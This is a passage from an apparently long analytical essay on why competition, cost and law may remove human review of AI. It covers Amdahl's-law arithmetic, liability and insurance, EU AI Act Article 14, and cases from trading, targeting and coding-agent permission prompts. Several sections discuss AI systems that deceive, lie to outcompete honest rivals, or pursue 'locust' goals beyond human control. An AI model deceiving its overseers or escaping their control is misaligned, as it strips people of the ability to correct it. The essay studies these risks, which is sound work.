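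The claim about quality also assumes that the AI is trying to do what people want. If it isn't, greater ability makes its unreviewed decisions more dangerous. Hendrycks expects selection to favour deceptive systems, so by his own account a company's results might look better without reviewers when they are actually worse. The company would probably still drop the reviewers, because it can only act on the results it sees.

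### The human hour and Amdahl's law

The argument from cost is at its strongest when AI becomes much faster. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up part of a task helps less and less as the remaining part comes to dominate the total time. If a share *h* of the original time stays the same and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

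1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If a process takes 100 hours, including one hour of human review, a company that skips the review finishes about 1% sooner, which customers might never notice. But if AI makes everything except the review 1,000 times faster, that company finishes in about six minutes, while a competitor that keeps the review needs about an hour and six minutes.

| Speed-up of everything else | Time with the review | Time without it | Ratio |
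|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 hours | 99 hours | 1.01 |
| 10 times | 10.9 hours | 9.9 hours | 1.1 |
| 100 times | 2.0 hours | 1.0 hour | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 1.1 hours | 0.1 hours | 11 |
| 10,000 times | 1.01 hours | 0.01 hours | 102 |

The review is as careful as before and still takes an hour. That hour used to be 1% of the total time, but now it makes the process eleven times slower than it would be without review. However fast the AI becomes, a process that includes the hour can never run more than 100 times faster than it did originally.

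The same calculation limits what better review tools can achieve. If the tools cut the review from an hour to six minutes, the company takes 12 minutes and its rival takes six. To bring the disadvantage back to 1%, the review would have to take 3.6 seconds, which is too short to study much evidence and less than a fifth of the time some military officers reportedly spent on each target. Whenever the AI gets faster, reviewers must spend less time on each run to keep the disadvantage constant. Hendrycks notes that microprocessors operate at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI that thought a million times faster than a person would experience each second as about 11 days.

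Costs follow the same pattern if AI work becomes as cheap as it is fast. At $60 an hour, the original process costs $6,000, including $60 for the review. If AI does the other 99 hours of work for $6, the company with a reviewer pays $66, while a rival without one pays $6.

The elevenfold figure matters most when each run depends on the one before. In a 40-hour week, the company with the reviewer can complete 36 runs in sequence, and its rival can complete 404. This could be decisive in research, where each experiment shapes the next, or in a battle. But if a company has 1,000 independent projects and enough reviewers, it can run them all at once and finish an hour after its rival, though it still has to pay for 1,000 hours of review.

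Human review is also less of a disadvantage when other steps are slow. Suppose that ten of the original 100 hours are physical work that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for concrete to set or for a cell culture to grow. If everything else except the review becomes 1,000 times faster, the process takes 11.1 hours with the review and 10.1 hours without it, a difference of only 10%. The competitive pressure to drop human review is therefore strongest in purely digital work, such as trading. Those who expect people to be outcompeted would answer that companies will try to remove the other delays too. In one of Critch's stories, companies stop using banks because waiting for them wastes time.

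Even a large ratio may not matter to customers. Someone who needs a bridge design by Friday gains little from having it an hour earlier, and may gladly pay $66 for a design that an engineer has checked rather than $6 for an unchecked one. Amdahl's law shows how much a human step slows a process, but not what the time is worth, or what the check is worth to whoever would bear the loss. The argument therefore works best where the faster competitor wins and somebody else bears the damage from errors.

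### The domestication reply

The main reply to Hendrycks, made by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), is that people decide which AI systems get copied. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or did not let them reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses Lewontin's minimal conditions to show that natural selection applies to AI, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses.

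Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. AI development is atypical on many of them. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can also redesign a whole system at once, whereas living things mostly change in small steps. For Boudry and Friederich, the most important difference is that people with foresight do the selecting. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control.

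But competition might force AI developers to select traits they don't want. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer over time. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and regulators and courts punish failures. For example, the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that regulators may find AI harder to control, because it has far more uses than a reactor or an aircraft and engineers understand it less well.

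Boudry and Friederich concede that a domesticated AI may also be dangerous. Some breeders select dogs for aggression, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree that Hendrycks's fears would be justified if AI systems began to copy themselves and compete for resources without human supervision. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that AI able to evolve could become dangerous well before it surpasses human intelligence. They make a similar distinction, as Boudry reports in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, treating "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, as a separate case.

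The reply is persuasive against the prediction that AI systems will become selfish, at least while people control which systems get copied. It is much weaker as an argument that human steps will survive. Developers, like breeders, select for what they or their customers want, and a company that pays for reviewers has good reason to want an agent that works without them. Such an agent could be fully domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense. Developers also compete with one another, so if customers prefer the faster agent, the developer that supplies it gains market share, however much foresight the others have.

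Aviation is also a favourable example, because the passengers who choose an airline are the people who die if its planes crash. The software company in the earlier example bears only 20% of the losses from its errors, and most of the people who bear the rest never chose to deal with it. Boudry and Friederich do make their optimism conditional on consumer preferences, regulation and liability, but most of the dispute over human oversight is about whether those conditions hold.

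Domestication does suggest one human step that might be kept with little delay, the decision to release, copy or withdraw a system. People make this decision once for each model, and an agent may act millions of times, so a month of review before release adds almost no time per action. But Amdahl's law applies here as well. If AI cut the time needed to develop a new model from a year to a day, a month of review would account for nearly all of the delay, and developers would be under pressure to shorten it. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI systems which improved themselves would plan their own evolution rather than undergo blind selection. That may be true, but AI systems would then control the selection, and people would have lost the control that makes domestication reassuring.

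### AI delegates and authority without human steps

If human steps cannot survive competition, defending them one at a time is a poor strategy. Hendrycks proposes shaping AI agents' motives, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Critch wants to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. Kulveit and colleagues suggest, among other measures, AI delegates that would represent people's interests faithfully and keep up with competitors better than people can. They also say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

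A delegate takes over the work of oversight, but the person still sets the aims. At the software company, the owner might tell a delegate what the product should do and which risks are unacceptable. The delegate would then judge all 1,000 changes at machine speed, so none would wait for a person.

In *Can goodness compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. Carlsmith thinks that human labour will become wildly uncompetitive for almost every purpose, and that only massive constraints on competition could preserve a major role for it in the long run. Human values might still compete if capable AI systems acted on them.

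Whether they could compete depends on what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. In game theory, a strategy-stealing argument shows that one player cannot be at a disadvantage because they can copy whatever the other player would do. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) applies this idea to people competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share their aims. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous one that wins them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for.

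Suppose people and their delegates start with 90% of the world's resources and unaligned AI systems have 10%. If the delegates can copy every successful move, people should end up with roughly 90% of the influence, even though no person took part in the individual decisions. That copying assumption fails if the delegates have handicaps their competitors don't, such as having to wait for a person's approval.

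In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai described a related and basic tension between deference and competitiveness. An AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, including a failure to understand the complex strategies that an unaligned AI might use. An AI that pursued the user's real long-term goals could do better, but the user would have less control over it.

Christiano replied that a user need not choose the strategy. He had in mind an instruction closer to "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". He added that the AI should respect what the user would want on reflection. Wei Dai objected that Christiano was relying on narrow instructions when he argued that the AI was safe, and on broad ones when he argued that it could compete. The objection has force because the broader the instruction, the more the AI has to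 interpret, and the harder it is for the user to tell whether it has done so faithfully. Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Carlsmith identifies handicaps that would remain even if engineers could make AI systems pursue any values they chose. An AI delegate that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies. People also need food, space and protection, which gives their delegates something to defend that a rival may not have. His most extreme example is a "locust" value system, whose only goal is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. An AI with these values might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner. A delegate meant to use those resources for people could not copy this strategy without destroying them.

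Delegates may be a partial answer to the question of whether human authority can last without human steps. A delegate can keep acquiring resources and options while its owner takes a week to decide how to use them, which is why flexibility matters so much in Christiano's definition. People would then oversee the work at human speed and could replace delegates that served them badly.

But an owner who cannot understand what a delegate has done, or cannot dismiss it, has only nominal authority. The delegate also has to avoid irreversible actions between the owner's reviews, even though a less cautious rival would gain from taking them. So delegates reduce the need for constant approval, but people still need reliable evidence that the delegates are faithful. Much of the technical work that would make human review cheaper, such as building tools that make an AI's behaviour easier to interpret,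 would also help provide that evidence.

Delegates also depend on courts and governments, because they can manage a person's property only while those institutions recognise that person's ownership. Kulveit and colleagues fear that states will have less reason to protect citizens once they no longer need their taxes or labour. They cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological growth. Millidge's example is the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting in a strong position.

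Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on competition, at least from locust-like systems. Agreements alone would not be enough, because such systems would have no reason to restrain themselves, so somebody would have to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith also finds this frightening, since the power to prevent them could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

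## The case that law and markets decide, whatever oversight costs

A company's gain from dropping a human reviewer depends on the reviewer's pay, what customers will buy, what the law allows and who pays when something goes wrong. Some writers think the last three matter more than the price of a review. Those who trust markets expect badly controlled AI to sell badly, so firms will pay for control. Others put law first and want legal duties and liability to make human review profitable or its removal illegal. Both groups can accept that review will always cost something and still deny that companies will stop using human reviewers.

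### Control as part of the product

The fullest statement of the market view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet. In their view, it may transform society, but over decades, and people can stay in control of it.

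They agree with Hendrycks more than one might expect about requiring human approval for every decision. They argue that this removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer approves decisions without properly checking them or a less safe competitor wins. But they regard such approval as one extreme of oversight. At the other extreme, a company leaves all safety decisions to the AI while it runs. Most of the controls they favour lie in between. Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring tools alert a person when the system departs from its expected behaviour, and circuit breakers halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. Engineers can also limit an agent's access to what its task needs and make its actions reversible.

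At the software company, the agent might have no access to customer records, release each change to 1% of users first, and withdraw it if errors rise. People would set the thresholds and respond to alarms instead of approving each of the 1,000 daily changes. Amdahl's law would limit speed much less here, because no change waits for a person. The oversight is still meaningful if the alarm comes while someone can reverse the damage.

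Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to pay for such controls because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Organisations also try a system on minor work before they trust it with major work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before letting it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to supervising machines.

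Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a cautious safety culture, leads the industry in safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that safety helped cause these outcomes. They may be right, but these are only a handful of companies in one industry, and a regulator took away Cruise's licence. It is also easy to see who was hurt in a crash and which vehicle was involved. These examples are good evidence that safety helps a company commercially when people can see the harm and an authority can stop the company from operating.

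Social media went differently, as they acknowledge. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms in their feeds, and market forces did little to make those feeds safer. People still dispute which harms the algorithms cause, so a company rarely suffers the immediate damage to its reputation that follows a crash.

Buyers can misjudge a product too. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One cause was that its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why AI spreads slowly in high-stakes work. The example also undermines their confidence in the market, because hospitals were using the tool before anyone established how poorly it worked.

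Their history of safety races supports the same conclusion. In steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, companies neglected safety because other people bore the cost. They write that the races ended once regulation made the companies bear that cost. So the market view relies heavily on law arriving in time. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators could act too late if adoption were very fast, but they had seen no such case in consequential tasks. An early one may be the software firm studied by He and colleagues, where human review fell behind as AI came to write most of the changes.

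In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace more than AI's capabilities will, and they still want many defences besides well-behaved models. But they now give more weight to the possibility that AI will automate AI research. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to leap suddenly. The 2026 essay announces regular tests to measure progress. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. The three see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones.

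They also criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. By that standard, an approval step should be kept only if it does something useful. The gap they describe suggests that people will remain most useful in open-ended work, but results there often take the longest to appear, which makes checking expensive in the model by Catalini, Hui and Wu.

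### Laws that add or remove a person

For decades, legislators have affected how many people are involved in automated processes, often by accident. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) collects examples from medicine, transport, finance and war. It counts anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as a human in the loop, even someone with no real influence on it.

Some laws explicitly require human oversight. Colorado requires "meaningful human review" when a government agency uses facial recognition to make decisions with legal effects, and the reviewers must have training and the authority to change the decision. Other requirements predate AI. Only certain professionals may write prescriptions, so software can recommend a drug, but one of them must write the prescription.

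Other laws give organisations a reason to involve a person in decisions. In the United States, developers of some medical software can avoid a costly approval process if a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's team worked with regulators to make sure its sepsis alert system qualified. Government agencies have a different motive, because due process challenges to an algorithm's use are harder to win if an official took part in the decision. Teachers in Houston successfully argued that an algorithm used to rate their work violated their right to due process, because they could not find out how it produced their ratings.

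Legal rules can also reduce human oversight. YouTube reportedly automates copyright takedowns partly because courts might expect a human reviewer to analyze fair use more fully, at greater expense. In medicine, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry that once diagnostic software outperforms doctors, a doctor who wrongly overrules it may be liable for malpractice. Doctors might then keep their jobs but learn not to disagree with the software. Where the law doesn't address oversight, speed and volume usually determine how much people review. In the first quarter of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos for breaking its rules, 5.7 million of them through automated flagging.

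Company law may protect human oversight less than it seems to. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) imagines a tax-preparation business whose algorithm updates itself whenever the tax code changes. Today its directors might need human specialists to check the updates to fulfil their duties. Once the algorithm outperforms the specialists, Fagan argues, the directors need only make sure that it stays better, just as nobody expects an accountant to check a calculator by hand. This is the legal counterpart of the claim that human review eventually makes decisions worse. The directors would still need an independent test of whether the algorithm was better, though, and the specialists might be the best people to provide it.

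Crootof and colleagues argue that lawmakers often add a person without asking what the person is for, though they take no general position on whether people or machines should decide. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers who fall into it assume that combining the two gives the best of both. For example, a self-driving car may follow a road well but handle strange debris badly, so a rule might require it to hand control to the driver when it meets debris. But a driver who has been passive for an hour cannot take over in an instant. American safety regulators found 16 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact.

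A driver in that position has no time to act but can still take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such people a "moral crumple zone" because they bear responsibility for a failure they could not prevent. Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers specify the person's role and then regulate the whole system around it, for instance by requiring alerts early enough for the driver to assess the situation.

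### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act goes some way towards making human oversight a legal requirement. Its first paragraph, reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

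The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, according to the text that Mishcon de Reya publishes. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* explains that the organisation using the system must give overseers training, authority and support.

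These provisions cover three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight: evidence, authority and a way to change the outcome. They cover the fourth, time, less fully, since Article 14 sets no minimum for a review. Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision, except in biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. For most other high-risk systems, a person on the loop could be enough.

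Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, objected to the draft of this article. Many AI systems produce more results than people can examine, so overseers must rely on samples, and serious failures may be too rare to appear in them. If one result in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. People may also react too slowly to prevent the harm. Experts who could do the job well are expensive and would find it dull at best. These are good objections to relying on overseers alone, but they are weaker against the rest of the article, such as the requirement that someone can stop the system.

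Article 14 does not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

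The delay is a problem for the view that law will keep people in the loop whatever they cost, because one aim of the Omnibus was to reduce the burden of regulation. The Omnibus postponed the other high-risk requirements too, so it did not single out human oversight, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it with a wider series of packages to simplify laws on matters from agriculture to defence. Even so, legislators respond to the cost of compliance much as companies do.

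### Liability and insurance

Kretschmer and colleagues would rather make firms liable for harmful outcomes than tell them in advance how to prevent harm, because firms can game such rules. Liability works by raising *s*, the share of a loss that the firm bears in the break-even rule. That share can be divided into two parts:

*s* = *o* + (1 − *o*) × *q* × *r*

Here *o* is the share of the loss the firm would bear anyway, through repairs and lost customers. The rest falls on other people. The variable *q* is the chance that they trace their loss to the firm and win a claim, and *r* is the fraction of the loss they then recover.

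Without liability, the software company bears 20% of each loss, and a review is worth $12 to it. Suppose victims have a 60% chance of winning in court (*q*) and recover 80% of what they lost. The company's share rises to 58% and the value of a review to about $35, so even the $30 review pays for itself. But if victims can rarely prove what caused their loss, and *q* is only 5%, the review is worth about $14 and the company drops it. Differences in *q* explain much of the contrast between self-driving cars and social media.

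The quality of oversight also depends on who is liable for mistakes. Crootof and colleagues point out that a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from an AI system is currently more likely to be liable than the developer. Developers therefore have a reason to keep a doctor in the process but less reason to help that doctor catch mistakes, which encourages nominal oversight.

Kretschmer and colleagues would divide liability according to who can prevent the harm. Their example is a car park that uses AI to read number plates. If the country changes its plate design, the developer should be responsible for updating the system. If someone gets in with a fake plate, the operator should bear the loss. For systems that keep learning from their users, such as chatbots, they would make developer and operator jointly liable for harm from manipulated data. They would also stop developers from using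 contracts to pass on the duty to correct unlawful results.

Insurance can strengthen these incentives or cancel them. If the software company insures its liability for a flat premium, a missed error again costs it only the original 20%, and a review is worth $12. If the insurer charges about $23 less for each reviewed change, the amount a review saves it on average, the review is worth $35 again. Compulsory insurance could also help when a company's possible losses exceed its assets. For a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion loss, an insurer would have to charge at least $1,000 without a review, and $400 with one that catches 60% of such errors. A company with only $20 million would then save $600 by keeping the review. For this to work, the insurer has to estimate a risk it has rarely or never seen, and to distinguish careful review from nominal review.

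Crootof and colleagues give an example of insurance that is less encouraging for human reviewers. IDx-DR, one of the few medical systems that make a diagnosis without a doctor, carries malpractice insurance because no doctor is involved. Patients may be no worse off, since somebody can still compensate them. But liability rewards a company for avoiding or covering losses by the cheapest means, which may not include a person. Anyone who values human authority for its own sake also needs a law that requires human oversight.

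### Strict and lax countries

A country that imposes such duties may lose business to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments will race to loosen their rules as a result, because a country that neglects safety will suffer most of the accidents itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents led to a backlash in many countries and no such race followed.

The comparison is better for hospitals and cars than for digital services, whose failures can harm customers anywhere. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by also covering foreign companies if they sell their systems in the EU or people there use the output. An American lender that uses AI to assess applicants in France cannot undercut French lenders by skipping oversight. But if both compete for borrowers in Brazil, the French lender may be the only one that has to pay for oversight.

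Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their argument, and coordination is hardest among armies. An army that keeps humans involved in its decisions acts more slowly, and its enemy may not accept the same delay. Campaigners have long wanted an international rule that requires human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. UN talks on autonomous weapons began in Geneva in 2014 but have not produced a treaty. The talks work by consensus, so a few governments can block what most want, and both the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules.

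Even a binding treaty could leave much of the problem unaddressed. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that rules focus on autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out systems that only recommend targets, though their recommendations can be just as lethal. An officer who approves a recommended target after twenty seconds would probably satisfy a rule requiring a human to make the decision.

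### Cheap duties and expensive ones

Cheaper oversight would give companies less reason to oppose many of these laws, which would make them easier to pass. It would also make them easier to enforce. Suppose a law required the software company to review every change, with a fine of $15 million for a year of breaches. That is close to the lower of the two maximum fines in myctrl.tools' *Human Oversight* for Article 14, which are €15 million and 3% of global turnover. At $30 a review, and with the original liability, the company gains $18 from each review it skips, or $4.5 million over 250 working days. The fine deters it only if the chance of getting caught is above 30%. If better tools cut the cost of a review to $13, the company gains only $250,000 a year by skipping reviews, and a one-in-sixty chance of getting caught is enough to deter it.

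The company's third option is to have someone click "approve" after ten seconds, which costs about 17 cents. Its choice then depends on the chance that an inspector can prove that nobody really looked. Tamper-evident records of what an agent did and what its reviewer saw would make review faster, and would also help inspectors expose nominal approval and victims prove their claims. Liability gives companies a reason to buy tools that keep such records. At a *q* of 60%, engineers have to bring the cost of a review below $35 for the company to keep it, rather than below $12.

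The two approaches can also interfere with each other. A law that specifies the form of oversight may rule out cheaper methods that work as well. If it requires two reviewers, for example, a company must pay both even when a tool lets one do the job reliably. If the law is vague, companies may buy whichever tool documents compliance most cheaply, even if it helps catch few errors. Legislators might also delay a requirement in the hope that engineers will soon make it easy to meet, and companies that expect a delay have less reason to fund that engineering.

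Law and markets have the least effect where buyers can't judge the product, victims can't trace the harm and no regulator requires a review. In those conditions, a company keeps only the reviews that directly save it money, so engineers may be able to preserve a review by making it cheaper.

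## Why humans have been removed from past and present systems

Making human review cheaper preserves it only if cost was the reason for removing it. An organisation might remove a human reviewer for at least three other reasons: the machine may judge better, the reviewer's judgment may worsen during the day as attention fades, or the law may allow or even push the organisation to do without the reviewer.

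These explanations lead to different predictions about what would happen if review became cheap and quick, and different evidence would support each of them.

| Why the person went | If review became cheap and quick | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Too slow or too costly | Organisations would keep people or bring them back | Review shrinks when work grows faster than staff |
| Worse judgement than the machine | Organisations would still drop people | Results improve when nobody overrides the machine, even with plenty of time |
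| Inconsistent or inattentive | Little would change, unless reviewers also faced fewer or more interesting decisions | Reviewers catch less the longer they work |
| The law allows or requires removal | Little would change until the rule did | Removal follows a change in the rules |

Several of these reasons can apply at once, and one can hide another. For example, a reviewer with too much work stops paying attention and then judges worse than the machine. A company that removes this reviewer can honestly cite a poor record, even though overwork caused it.

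### Stock trading

Electronic trading is the clearest case of people being replaced because they were slow. In January 2005 the New York Stock Exchange still relied on specialists, who matched buyers and sellers on the trading floor. A small order that could trade at once took 10.1 seconds on average, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By October 2009 it took 0.7 seconds. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from 79% to 25%, as orders moved to electronic competitors.

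The specialists had been useful. The economists Terrence Hendershott and Pamela Moulton studied the exchange's move to automatic trading in 2006 and 2007. They found that prices became more efficient, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made immediate trading more expensive. Faster trading prevailed despite the higher cost.

The law also encouraged exchanges to remove people from trading. Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005 and put into effect in 2007, generally stopped trading venues from ignoring a better price elsewhere. But it protected only prices that a computer could trade against immediately, so an exchange that kept a person involved in executing trades lost the protection.

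Cheaper review would not have kept people in these trading jobs. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured how long a profitable price gap lasted between a stock index future in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to react to a flash of light, so the typical gap would have closed before even an unpaid reviewer with perfect tools could respond.

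People still set trading limits and stop malfunctioning programs, but they can be slow at that too. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes while its staff tried to work out what its software was doing.

### Chess

Chess is a better test of judgement, because some forms allow players almost unlimited time. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in León in which both players could consult a computer. He drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had recently beaten 4–0 without computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were unusually good at deciding which program to trust and which moves to examine further.

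That skill lost its value as the programs improved. The best programs are now rated at around 3,600, while Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from separate pools of players, but a gap that large implies that the human would score less than 2% of the points against the program. A partner that much weaker can help only in the rare positions the program evaluates wrongly, and does damage with every mistaken override. Nobody can date the change exactly, but by the late 2010s many strong players thought that the human partner added little or nothing.

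Human review can stop adding value even when cost and delay aren't a problem. In correspondence chess, the international federation lets players use computers and typically gives them 50 days for ten moves. Yet the top players now draw the great majority of their games, because the programs on both sides leave so few errors for a person to find. If a human reviewer adds nothing with five days per move, a faster review tool won't help. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so the result doesn't carry over to work in which people have to decide what they want.

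### Military targeting

Armies generally keep a person in decisions to attack, but the pace of operations can leave that person with little to do. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that an AI system produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Its sources described approvals taking about twenty seconds. The army disputed the account and said its analysts must verify each target independently.

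If the report is right, reviewers' pay can't explain such short approvals. At an illustrative 20 minutes each, checking 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, which 50 officers could complete in a month. Israel had called up roughly 300,000 reservists and could presumably have spared 50, though confirming someone's identity may take far longer than 20 minutes. According to the magazine's sources, the army authorised officers to rely on Lavender after checking a sample of a few hundred cases and finding it right about 90% of the time. Commanders wanted targets quickly and had decided that an error rate of one in ten was acceptable, and cheaper review would not have changed that decision.

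Better tools can shorten the time an officer spends on each target. In 2024, Emelia Probasco of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington described how a US Army corps used AI-based software in its exercises. About 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which would leave each of the 20 people 72 seconds per decision. It planned to use the labour it saved to make more decisions. No treaty sets a minimum time for such a review, so each army decides how to divide the saved labour between making more decisions and reviewing each one for longer.

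### Airliners

Airlines reduced cockpit crews for decades and then stopped at two people. Around 1950, a long-distance airliner might have carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better radios and navigation equipment replaced the radio operator and navigator, and computers later took over much of the engineer's work. In 1981, a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets. The Boeing 767 entered service with a cockpit crew of two in 1982, and the much larger 747-400 followed in 1989.

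Airlines have had good reason to go further. The bank UBS estimated in 2017 that pilotless aircraft could save the industry about $35 billion a year. But US rules require at least two pilots on every airline flight. In Europe, the industry has explored letting one pilot rest during the cruise while the other flies alone. Researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported in 2025 that they could not show that this was as safe as current two-pilot flying.

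Airlines are competitive, yet they have kept an expensive second pilot for more than forty years, mostly because the law requires it. It helps that the law binds every competitor and that the second pilot works alongside the first, so the flight takes no longer. If the second pilot costs the airline $200 an hour, an illustrative figure, and the aircraft carries 150 people, each passenger pays $1.33 an hour. Passengers may want to pay it, since 54% of respondents in a survey published by UBS said they would be unlikely to board a plane without a pilot. The role would probably not have lasted if the second pilot had to approve each movement of the controls.

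### How users supervise coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

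Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have shifted from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. This is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The interpretation is reasonable, but interruptions in 9% of turns don't show that anybody was watching the other 91%. Many interruptions also had little to do with preventing harm. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the change may also be a selection effect, because users who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to stay.

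Two other findings help distinguish the explanations. In data from Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses use to build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. If users were withdrawing only where little could go wrong, one would expect more involvement in complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which fits the cost explanation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

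Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accepted 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many users were clicking by reflex, but the rate alone can't show this, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were dangerous.

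In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. Users review a plan once, before the work starts, and decide whether it describes what they want done. Permission prompts in the same product require them to judge whether a particular command is safe, and a developer may see hundreds in a day. Plans probably give people more to object to, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that people approve whatever an agent shows them. Their attention seems to depend heavily on what they are asked and how often.

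Clicking on a prompt takes a second or two, and even a developer who answers 100 prompts a day at five seconds each spends only about eight minutes on them. The bigger problem is that the agent stops until the developer comes back. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, partly because human reviewers in its own experiment missed most of the dangerous commands.

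### Staff time at Anthropic

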